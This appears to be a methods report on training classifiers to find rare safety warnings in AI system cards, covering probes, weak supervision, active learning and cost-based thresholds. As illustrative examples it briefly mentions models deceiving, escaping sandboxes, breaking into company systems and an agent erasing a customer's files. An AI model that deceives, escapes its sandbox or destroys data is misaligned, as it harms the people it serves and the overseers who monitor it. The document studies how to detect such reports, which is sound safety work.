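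Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam email and dishonest answers by a language model. For each task, they used a few positives with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, and recall at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives. The table gives the average gain from using the large set of negatives, for the five best types of probe.

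| Task | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on email | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on email | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

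The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, but they lowered recall when the probes were used on a different kind of text. A team that trains on one developer's system cards and then screens another's may also get lower recall.

The task for these probes was easier than classifying warnings would be, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the underlying language model already classified correctly, and spam is a simple concept for such models. Still, a coder who has read 2,000 passages to find ten warnings has already labelled the negatives, so using them takes no extra labelling. They can also be combined with class weighting, as the linear probes in this experiment used a weighted loss.

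Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by about 10 points for the best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making ten or twenty times as many reduced performance, probably because the probes learned the language model's style and because some of the invented emails were nearly alike. A language model asked to write safety warnings may well also produce obvious ones, which a classifier needs the least help to find.

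### Learning from positive and unlabelled text

A team might have twenty warnings that journalists and bloggers have pointed out, and thousands of passages that no one has coded. Treating all the uncoded passages as negative would train the classifier to reject the undiscovered warnings among them.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that this does less damage than one might expect. Let $\ell=1$ mean that someone has labelled a passage as a warning, and let $g(x)$ be the score of a classifier trained to separate labelled passages from unlabelled ones. Only warnings have labels. If every warning has the same chance $c$ of having one, then

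$$g(x)=P(\ell=1\mid x)=P(y=1\mid x)\cdot c\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{g(x)}{c}$$

If the collection contains 100 warnings and the team knows 20 of them, $c$ is 0.2. A passage with a score of 0.15 then has a 0.15/0.2 = 75% probability of being a warning, and a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5 corresponds to even odds. Dividing by $c$ doesn't change the ranking, so a team that only needs to rank the passages can use $g$ as it is.

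The team doesn't know $c$ in advance, but can estimate it by holding out some of the labelled warnings and averaging their scores. In an artificial example with a true value of 0.2, Elkan and Noto got 0.1928 from 20 held-out positives. They also tested the method on a protein database, where they had identified by hand 348 positives among 4,906 unlabelled records. The method outperformed the best earlier one.

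Dividing the number of known warnings by $c$ also estimates the total number of warnings, here 20/0.2 = 100. This works only if the known warnings come from the same collection as the unlabelled text. If they come from elsewhere, such as older system cards, the data cannot determine the prevalence.

The assumption that every warning is equally likely to have a label is weak for safety warnings. Journalists notice a model breaking into a company's systems, but seldom notice a half-sentence about the limits of a test. Suppose 40 of the 100 warnings are conspicuous and 60 are hedged, and the 20 known ones are all conspicuous. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly gives conspicuous warnings a score of 0.5 and hedged ones a score of zero. The estimate of $c$ is then 0.5, the estimated total is 40, and the corrected scores look excellent, but the classifier flags none of the 60 hedged warnings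 and the estimated total leaves them out.

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for biased labels need either an estimate of each positive's chance of being labeled or restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. It proposes a more general assumption. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many synthetic datasets so that it could classify new data in one pass, without further training. The model beat four standard methods on average AUC and accuracy across 20 benchmarks, though these contained tables of data, not documents. If the known warnings include no hedged ones, a team does better to have someone label a random sample by hand than to look for a better correction.

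### Weak supervision and ETO's AI safety classifier

Weak supervision replaces most hand labels with rules. Experts write short labelling functions, such as "positive if the passage contains 'escaped' and 'sandbox'". Each function labels some passages and skips the rest. Software combines the results into probable labels, and an ordinary classifier learns from those. Because it learns from the whole text of each passage, the classifier may recognise some warnings that the rules miss.

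The closest example to this task is a classifier of research articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses it to count articles on AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labeled 2,806 articles as relevant to AI safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

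The team added 15,000 unlabelled articles on AI and wrote 83 labelling functions, of which 69 matched words, text patterns or dates and 14 used groups of similar articles. In the development set, 99% of the articles got a vote from at least one function, and each article got about five votes on average. A logistic regression trained on the combined votes reached a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on articles that staff had labelled.

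Those figures are respectable for a concept on which people agree three quarters of the time, but staff had assembled the test set from likely candidates. ETO reports an F1 of 76.3% for relevant articles and an average F1 of 82.5% across relevant and irrelevant ones. Together, these figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were relevant and that the classifier flagged about 13% of the irrelevant ones. With the same error rates on 20,000 passages containing 100 warnings, the classifier would find 80 warnings and raise about 2,600 false alarms, a precision of 3%.

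Two of ETO's choices would also lower recall on system cards. First, ETO kept only labelling functions with a precision of at least 74%. Many keywords can pass that test when three articles in ten are relevant, but hardly any would when one passage in 200 is a warning, and those few would describe the most explicit failures. Second, under the codebook, coders assume that an article doesn't qualify if its argument or relevance is unclear. This is sensible for counting articles by country, where false positives distort the totals, but in a search for warnings it would exclude many of the hedged statements.

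In weak supervision, experts write rules for the words they expect, so the labels are typically poorest for warnings in unexpected language. A team can look for this problem by reading a sample of the passages that no rule labeled.

### Prompting a language model with the codebook

A large language model can classify passages without training on the task. The prompt contains the codebook, a few coded examples, the passage with its surrounding paragraph, and an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". The model returns a label, and some systems also show the probability the model assigned to each answer, which can serve as a score.

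*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites work by Halterman and Keith on political texts, in which supplying the codebook instead of just a label's name materially changed how valid the measurements were. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compresses the codebook to a definition of at most ten words, five keywords and a two-sentence description of the data. Ten words can't express the rule that a mitigation counts if it reveals an earlier gap, though they might be enough for "reports of protests".

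A common way to choose prompt examples is to pick the coded passages most similar to the one being classified. With 199 negatives for every warning, those passages will nearly always be negative, and the model may repeat the label it sees in every example. Including a few warnings in every prompt avoids this.

CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) used prompts to find research on two other topics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised each article's title and abstract in one sentence, then classified the summary. Precision was 88% and recall 100% for research on developing large language models, compared with 86% and 73% for chip design and manufacturing. The method needed far fewer labelled articles than ordinary training. The summary step would be a mistake for system cards, since the summary may leave out a warning that takes up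 only half a sentence of a paragraph.

The formula for correcting prevalence can't rescale a prompted model's scores, because the model has no known training prevalence for the task. To learn how often a passage scored 0.9 is a warning, a team has to check the scores against passages it has coded itself.

### Reasoning before answering

Language models often answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning first, but Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that this can reduce recall when few false alarms are acceptable. They tested models on detecting unsafe text and answers that a source document didn't support. Each model classified the same texts with and without reasoning, and the researchers used the probability of the final label as the score for each text.

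Chegini and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text. With reasoning, the model found 76.9% of unsafe text at the default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. When they raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of safe text, recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, recall was 40.0% at the same 1% false positive rate.

At these rates, on the 20,000 passages, the model would find about 40 warnings without reasoning and 14 with it, and raise about 199 false alarms either way. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning would find 77 warnings and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

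Reasoning pushed the model's scores to the extremes. In one case, the model initially gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. When wrong answers score as high as right ones, no threshold can separate them.

The gap between models with and without reasoning narrowed when Chegini and colleagues allowed 3% or 5% of safe text to be flagged, although models without reasoning often stayed ahead. Classifier B flags 4.5% of negatives (905 false alarms), while classifier A flags 0.1%. Reasoning should therefore hurt less if someone wants high recall and will read B's false alarms than if they want A's short list.

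Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked worse than using its label probabilities. For QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, average recall at the 1% limit was 30.6% using label probabilities without reasoning and 10.0% using stated confidence. Models tend to repeat a few numbers, so many passages get the same score and a threshold can't separate them. Averaging the label probabilities from runs with and without reasoning worked better. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average.

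Results from 2026 on whether reasoning improves classification are mixed. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), which studies attempts to manipulate AI systems, found that reasoning did not improve F1 for any of the Gemini, Claude and GPT models it compared, though it allowed them only a little reasoning. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on classifying astronomical observations, found that reasoning made the smallest model much less accurate, made no clear difference to a mid-sized one, and helped the strongest models most.

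Neither comparison fixed the rate of false alarms, so it remains unclear whether the newer models still lose recall at strict limits. A team can test this by running its coded passages both ways and comparing recall at the number of false alarms its readers can handle. With only ten warnings, each one found or missed changes recall by ten percentage points, so the test would show only a large difference.

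## Finding more positives without repeating the bias of the first ones

At a prevalence of 0.5%, 1,000 randomly chosen passages contain about five warnings, so a coder who wants 50 would have to read about half of the 20,000 passages. Teams therefore search for keywords, sample more heavily from text that seems likely to contain warnings, or use a partly trained classifier to choose the next passages to label. These methods find warnings much faster than random sampling, but they mostly find the kinds of warning that the team already had in mind.

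### Keyword search and stratified sampling

A keyword can be precise and still give a lopsided set of examples. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) describes a search for news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful search term. "Birth control" seems precise enough, but articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic views. Someone who searches system cards for "sandbox" may likewise find a good set of warnings about sandbox escapes but none about tests that ended too early.

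*Quantifying Organizational Environmental Action from Web Data and Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Shore and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such searches miss. The researchers looked for environmental activities on the websites of Jewish congregations in the United States, and an expert labelled 1,200 random chunks of text. A list of 143 words, phrases and word stems found 94% of the chunks that the expert marked as positive, and a search by similarity of meaning found 87%. The paper's discussion reports that keywords miss more, which contradicts its results. Neither figure is precise, because the researchers had planned for only about 1% positives, or a dozen in the sample. Such searches could miss, for example, a synagogue's announcement of a new charging station for electric cars, which was worded as a pun about charging your soul.

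They also had a cheap language model read all 1.58 million chunks without searching first, which cost $154. At that rate, 20,000 passages would cost about two dollars, so a team with a collection of that size has little reason to filter by keyword before using a language model. Human labelling is the expensive part, and keywords are more useful for deciding what people should read.

Stratified sampling does this without excluding any passages. The team sorts all passages into tiers, for example by how many keywords they contain, and labels some from every tier but most from the top one. Suppose the team can label 1,000 passages, and the 100 warnings fall into three tiers as follows.

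| Tier | Passages | Warnings in the tier | Passages labelled | Warnings found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 60 | 500 | 30 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 25 | 300 | 1.9 |
| Low | 15,000 | 15 | 200 | 0.2 |

The team finds about 32 warnings instead of five. But the low tier contains 15% of the warnings and supplies less than 1% of the examples, so the classifier will learn almost nothing about warnings phrased in unexpected words.

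Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, describes work with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group on about 2.8 million pages of California police records. The aim was to find the first page of each notice telling an officer that they were under investigation. Andrews scored every page by how many of nine text patterns it matched, such as "internal affairs" or a memo's "To:" line, and sampled pages from high, medium and low score tiers. Counties format these notices differently, so Andrews also capped the number of pages from any one county. A team screening system cards could cap each developer's share for the same reason.

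This produced 1,648 labelled pages, 291 of them positive. People reviewed 462, and a language model checked the labels on the rest. Andrews used the keyword score only to choose pages, not as an input to the classifier. Word frequencies worked better than sentence embeddings at every setting, because a notice to an officer under investigation and a notice to a witness mean nearly the same thing but differ in a few phrases. The classifier also used features that recorded whether "you" appeared near "subject" or "witness".

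A classifier trained on the other pages reached 92.7% recall and 72.7% precision on the 462 pages that people had reviewed. Andrews cautions that these results describe the stratified sample, not the whole corpus. Notices that matched few patterns were less likely to enter either the training or the test data, so the classifier could miss many of them with little effect on its measured recall.

Weighting can correct the estimate if the team recorded what share of each tier it sampled. In the table above, the team labels one in 75 low-tier passages, so each warning it finds there should count as 75. It finds so few, though, that one more or one fewer changes the estimated total a great deal. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) recommends a random sample of the leftover material for this purpose, and warns that very small samples from large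 low-scoring tiers give imprecise estimates.

A language model can do the sorting instead of keywords. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a model first filtered comments by topic, using a setting meant to favour recall, and kept 25,974. The researchers then drew 5,000 of these for human coders, aiming for 40% positives, up from about 30%. Only language models checked the comments that the filter excluded, and the researchers acknowledge that having humans code a sample would have given stronger evidence.

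### The active-learning loop

Active learning replaces the fixed keyword list with a classifier that improves as people label more passages. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. People label an initial set that contains some warnings and some negatives.
2. They train a classifier on everything labelled so far.
3. The classifier scores every unlabelled passage.
4. A selection rule uses the current classifier to pick a batch, for example 100 passages.
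5. People label the batch and add it to the training set.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the labelling budget runs out, then train the final classifier.

The best-known selection rule is least-confidence sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called uncertainty sampling. With two classes, it picks the passages whose scores are closest to 0.5:

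$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\left|\,p(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

A classifier should learn more from a label for a passage it is unsure about than from one for a passage it already gets right. Lewis and Gale found that choosing newswire stories to label this way cut the number of labels needed for a given performance by as much as 500-fold.

Labelling the passages that score near 0.5 assumes that confident scores are correct. Suppose all the warnings in the initial set concern biological weapons. The classifier learns to recognise that subject and gives "the agent erased a customer's files" a score of 0.02. The coders then label hundreds of passages about laboratory protocols and chemistry tests, because those score near 0.5. The classifier gets better at judging passages about biology, but the coders never see the sentence about the erased files. Warnings about deception could be missed in the same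 way.

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, ran into this problem when they built classifiers to keep advertisements off pages with pornography, hate speech and similar content. Active learning repeated its early mistakes and left important parts of the rare class out of the training data. In their experiments, paying people to search for examples worked much better. However, they simulated the search by drawing positives at random from pages that already had labels, which left out the bias of real searchers, who find what they think to look for. In their commercial system, they found that combining search with active learning worked better than using either alone.

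### Silcock and Löwe's experiment

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning can correct a biased start. They built two tasks in which about 1% of the documents were positive and the positives belonged to known subgroups.

In the social media task, the positives were comments containing hate speech against a religious group, and they made up 424 of the 31,587 comments in the training pool. The biased initial set contained 50 positives, all directed at Muslims, and 50 random negatives. It had no hate speech against Jews, Christians, Hindus, atheists or three other groups, although these seven subgroups made up more than half of the positives. In the news task, the positives were articles on world affairs or sport, reduced to 1% of the pool, and the negatives were articles on business, science and technology. The 50 starting positives were all about world affairs.

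From there, Silcock and Löwe used each strategy to choose ten batches of 100 documents, retraining a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, after every batch. They compared eight strategies with random sampling and ran each combination 25 times with different random seeds.

Discriminative active learning (DAL), which Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, introduced for images, ignores the classifier's scores. It trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled documents from unlabelled ones:

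$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\,P(\text{unlabelled}\mid\Psi(x))$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the main classifier's internal representation of document $x$, a list of numbers. DAL picks the documents that the second classifier is most confident are unlabelled, which are those least like anything labelled so far. If the labelled set is full of biology, the sentence about erased files should stand out. DAL builds each batch in small groups to avoid choosing 100 near-duplicates. It treats each group as labelled and retrains the second classifier before picking the next. Silcock and Löwe used 20 groups of five.

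Of the other strategies, BALD also selects uncertain documents, measuring how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Core-Set picks documents far from any labelled one. BADGE selects for both uncertainty and variety, and CAL picks documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. Two variants of DAL are designed to balance each batch between predicted positives and predicted negatives. The table gives average results from the biased start.

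| Strategy | Hate speech: recall on missing subgroups | Hate speech: recall on starting subgroup | Hate speech: F1 | News: recall on missing subgroup | News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
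| CAL | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| DAL | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On hate speech, DAL found 55% of the positives in the missing subgroups, while least confidence found 2%. DAL's F1 was not significantly below the best. But every strategy produced a poor classifier, with precision under 20%. DAL's overall recall of 54% and F1 of 0.16 imply a precision of roughly 10%, which is about the same as classifier B's, but classifier B had far higher recall.

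The 2% for least confidence is low partly because the classifier flagged very little. It found only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, and even when Silcock and Löwe started it from a representative set of positives, it found just 5% overall. The gap between the starting subgroup and the missing ones is therefore a better measure of bias. Random sampling left a large gap, finding 49% of the starting subgroup but 17% of the missing ones, while DAL closed it.

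In ten rounds, DAL picked 101 positives, 94 of them from the missing subgroups. Least confidence picked 69, about 27 of them from those subgroups. Random sampling would find only about eight positives from the missing subgroups, yet it produced a classifier with higher recall on them than least confidence did. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain the poor result for least confidence. Perhaps the hundreds of borderline negatives it also selected made the classifier less likely to flag unfamiliar documents.

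On news, the choice of active-learning strategy hardly affected recall on the missing subgroup. Silcock and Löwe suggest this was because the classifier could already tell positives from negatives well. About 50–60% of the unlabelled articles it predicted to be positive really were, compared with about 10% for hate speech. Once a few sports articles had entered the training set, the classifier could recognise the rest. DAL did worse here because it used most of its labels on unusual negatives. It picked 83 positives, compared with 219 for least confidence, and DAL's F1 was ten points lower.

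Finding safety warnings is probably more like the hate speech task than the news task, because the warnings are varied, often hedged, and hard even for trained coders to agree on. But Silcock and Löwe tested only two collections and one small model, and an initial set drawn entirely from one subgroup is more biased than the sets most keyword searches would produce.

Other evidence suggests that the starting examples matter less than this. In *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024) simulated screening 5,920 research papers, 48 of them relevant, for a review of software faults. They ran the simulation 48 times, starting from a different relevant paper each time. The order in which the relevant papers surfaced did not differ significantly between runs. The hardest one took about 1,318 papers to find, with a standard deviation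 of only 20. Changing the model made much more difference, especially changing how it turned text into numbers.

Byrne and colleagues always showed the screener the paper with the highest score and continued until the screener had seen all 48. The hard cases eventually came up because the easy ones ran out. A team that stops after 1,000 labels and leaves the rest to a classifier may never see the hard cases. The 48 papers also came from one review on a narrow topic, so they were probably more similar to each other than warnings about weapons are to warnings about lost data.

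### Starting from a language model's judgements

A general-purpose language model has been trained on text about deception and data loss as well as biological weapons, so it might supply a broader set of first examples. Chou and Chou (2025), in *LAUD*, tried this on 100,000 product names to find coffee and tea. A language model without task-specific training picked the eight names it rated most likely to be coffee and the eight it rated least likely, and a person checked them. Nine rounds of uncertainty sampling brought the total to 160 labels. Precision on coffee rose from 18% before task-specific training to 98% after it.

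Chou and Chou measured only precision, but their counts allow a rough check on recall. The classifier trained on a person's labels flagged 4,249 products as coffee, of which about 4,160 were correct. When Google's Gemini supplied the labels instead, the classifier flagged only 2,535, so it can't have found more than about 60% of the coffee. Its estimated precision was still 95%, because precision doesn't measure the coffee it missed. Choosing the most confident examples is also a weakness in a search for warnings, because those will be the explicit warnings and not the hedged ones.

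PriorAL, the method in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a large model's judgements throughout the process. It starts by labelling a random batch. In every round it then multiplies the large model's probability for each class by that of the small classifier being trained, and rescales the results. People label passages from the part of the pool where this combined prediction is uncertain, and the rest enters the training set with the large model's labels.

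PriorAL cut the number of labels needed by more than half on some image collections, but helped little on text. On one set of questions sorted by type, it reached 96.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class), compared with 95.4% for the best ordinary strategy and 43% for the large model alone. Even the rarest class in any of the text collections was several times more common than warnings are here. With warnings, the large model's labels could do harm, because nobody checks the confident ones. If it confidently labels hedged warnings as negative, the small classifier learns to reject them.

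### Recall by type of warning

Overall recall is an average of the recall on each type of warning, weighted by how common the type is:

$$R=\sum_g s_g R_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of all warnings that belong to type $g$, and $R_g$ is the recall on that type. Two classifiers can have the same average recall and miss very different warnings, as in this invented example.

| Type of warning | Number | Found by classifier X | Found by classifier Y |
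|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or hacking | 70 | 68 | 56 |
| Deception | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| Data loss | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Classifiers X and Y both have a recall of 80%, and if they raise the same number of false alarms, their precision and F1 are also equal. But X misses nine of the ten warnings about data loss, so someone who used it to compare how often developers report different hazards would conclude that models almost never destroy data. If X found two more warnings about weapons, it could even score higher overall than Y while still missing those nine.

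Silcock and Löwe's results show that recall can differ widely between subgroups even without a biased start. When the initial set represented all the religions, random sampling led to a recall of 35% overall but only 3% on the subgroup with the lowest recall. The 3% is a rough figure because some subgroups had very few test comments, and one had only one.

Small numbers will be a problem for safety warnings too. If a classifier finds eight of ten data-loss warnings, its true recall on that type could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Samples this small can still reveal a very large difference in recall between two types of warning. Coders can make that comparison possible by recording the type of each warning as they label it.

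They can do this only for types they know about. As Silcock and Löwe point out, a team that knew what its initial set lacked could simply search for it. It therefore makes sense to have several people search independently, and to reserve part of each batch for passages chosen by DAL or at random. If one of those passages is a new type of warning, the team can add the type to the codebook and search for more like it.

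## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed warning and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed warning does more harm, the threshold should be lower, and a short calculation shows how much lower.

### The cost-based threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a passage is a warning, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed warning. Flagging the passage costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, since it produces a false alarm with probability $1-p$. Leaving it unflagged costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when

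$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}<p\,c_{FN}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. If it is 25 times worse, the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%, so it makes sense to flag a passage that is 95% likely to contain no warning.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version in which correct labels can also have costs. This matters here because a flagged passage takes the same time to read whether or not it is a warning. If reading a passage has cost $r$ and overlooking a warning has cost $L$, the rule becomes $p>r/L$. The two versions agree if $c_{FP}=r$ and $c_{FN}=L-r$, because overlooking a warning saves the cost of reading it.

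Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. A well-known dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake with passages is to count the cost of reading false alarms but not the cost of reading real warnings. This mistake hardly changes the threshold at a cost ratio of 25 to 1, but would change it noticeably at 2 to 1.

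One of the rule's three assumptions is that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the passages with a score of 0.04 are warnings. Training on balanced classes inflates the scores, so when 0.5% of passages are warnings, the 3.8% threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.89. If the scores are wrong in less predictable ways, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. That takes a lot of labelling, because if nine of 300 labelled passages are warnings, the estimated share of warnings is 3%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

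The rule also assumes that people know the costs, and that the value of reading one passage doesn't depend on which others they read. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that a fixed budget breaks the second assumption. If a team has time to read only 1,000 passages, it should read the 1,000 with the highest scores, whatever the costs. The team can then compare classifiers by how many warnings each puts in its top 1,000.

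### Why marginal precision decides between A and B

Classifier A misses 40 warnings and raises 20 false alarms, while classifier B misses five and raises 905. If a missed warning costs as much as $k$ false alarms, A's errors cost $20+40k$ and B's cost $905+5k$. B is better when

$$905+5k<20+40k\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>\frac{885}{35}\approx 25.3$$

B finds 35 more warnings but raises 885 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing one warning is at least as bad as raising about 25 false alarms.

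Marginal precision gives the same answer. It is the share of warnings among the additional flagged passages, here 35 of 920, or 3.8%. Flagging those passages is worthwhile if 3.8% is above the cost-based threshold. B's overall precision of 9.5% is the wrong figure because it includes the 60 warnings that A finds anyway. Suppose a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, which makes the threshold 9.1%. B's overall precision is above that threshold, which would favor B, but its errors are as bad as 955 false alarms, compared with 420 for A.

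The 3.8% is an average. If A and B are the same classifier at two thresholds, a team can also choose a threshold in between. The table adds two invented settings and the option of flagging everything, shown at the bottom.

| Passages flagged | Warnings found | Overall precision | Marginal precision | Extra false alarms per extra warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (A) | 60 | 75% | 75% | 0.3 |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 16.7% | 5 |
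| 500 | 91 | 18.2% | 3.7% | 26 |
| 1,000 (B) | 95 | 9.5% | 0.8% | 124 |
| 20,000 (all) | 100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 3,799 |

On these numbers, A is the best setting only if a miss is less than five times as bad as a false alarm, and B only if it is more than 124 times as bad. Between 26 and 124 times, the team should flag 500 passages. If a miss is 50 times as bad, B is better than A, but the last 500 passages B flags contain only four warnings and aren't worth reading. A team that compares only two settings can therefore choose the better one and still read far more passages than it should.

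### What the common measures assume about costs

Researchers often choose a threshold or a classifier by its score on a standard measure without mentioning costs, but the measure still implies them. Shirdel, Di Mauro and Liotta (2026), in *A framework for binary classification evaluation metrics*, show that common measures such as accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa each reduce to a single break-even ratio between what people invest and what they gain. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers evaluating yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

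F-beta is the usual choice for people who care more about recall. It combines precision and recall, with a parameter $\beta$ that sets the weight on recall:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2\,FN+FP}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the F1 score. A missed warning has $\beta^2$ times the weight of a false alarm, so F2 gives a miss the weight of four false alarms, although people often describe it as counting recall twice as much as precision.

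However, that weight isn't quite a cost ratio. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, showed that one minus F-beta equals the total cost of the errors divided by a term that grows with the number of flagged passages. If two classifiers' errors cost the same, the one that flags more therefore gets a higher F-beta, whether or not the extra flags are correct. Between A and B, B gets the higher F-beta once $\beta^2$ is above about 15, but its errors cost less in total only when $\beta^2$ is above 25.

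The implied threshold also depends on how good the classifier is. The denominator of F-beta equals $\beta^2$ times the number of warnings plus the number of flagged passages. Flagging more passages therefore raises the score only if

$$\text{marginal precision}>\frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

A has an F1 of 0.67, so additional flags improve its score only if at least a third of them are warnings. For B, whose F1 is 0.17, the minimum is about 9%. A team that tunes its threshold to maximize F1 therefore accepts more false alarms per additional warning from a poor classifier than from a good one, even though it never chose to do so. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) report in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* that F1 sometimes ranks a set of classifiers exactly as precision alone or recall alone would, despite its reputation as a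 compromise between the two.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so a team can see how much precision it would lose by finding more warnings and choose a threshold. The area under the curve, often called average precision, can mislead because it combines thresholds the team would use with thresholds it never would. A classifier that is excellent at 30% recall can therefore score higher than one that is better at 95% recall. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that average precision, like precision itself, also changes with prevalence.

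The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the classifier's labels, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative:

$$MCC=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is about zero for a classifier that guesses at random, and undefined for one that flags nothing, because the denominator is zero. When warnings are rare, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall, so halving precision lowers it about as much as halving recall, even if lower precision means a few more hours of reading and lower recall means losing half the warnings. Classifier A scores 0.67 and Classifier B scores 0.29.

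### LLM4SCREENLIT and the cost of a missed paper

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examines how much the choice of measure matters in screening research papers for systematic reviews, which aim to find all the research on a question. This task resembles the search for warnings because relevant papers are rare and a reviewer will probably never see one that the screening rejects.

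Madeyski and colleagues first benchmarked 18 language models on screening papers for three medical reviews. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant. Gemma 7B rejected every paper and still had an accuracy of 96.17%, the highest of the four models they compared in detail. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant papers but had the lowest accuracy of the four, 91.80%. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers.

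Gemma's poor performance shows in its MCC, but Athene 70B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 0.29 despite making different errors. Athene found 47 relevant papers with 82 false alarms, while Llama found 82 relevant papers with 281 false alarms. Llama found 35 more papers but raised 199 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a relevant paper is worse than about six false alarms.

To take such costs into account, Madeyski and colleagues proposed a weighted MCC. It counts every relevant paper $w$ times, whether the model found it or missed it, and then applies the usual formula:

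$$WMCC=\frac{w\,(TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN)}{\sqrt{(w\,TP+FP)(w\,TP+w\,FN)(TN+FP)(TN+w\,FN)}}$$

With $w=10$, their default, Llama scores 0.48 and Athene 0.40.

They then applied the measures to a benchmark of nine models on 24 reviews in software engineering. For one review of 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant, a different model scored highest on each of accuracy, MCC and weighted MCC.

| Model | Why someone might choose it | Relevant papers found | False alarms | Relevant papers lost |
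|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Highest accuracy | 189 | 213 | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Highest MCC | 289 | 331 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | Highest weighted MCC | 485 | 1,743 | 5.8% |
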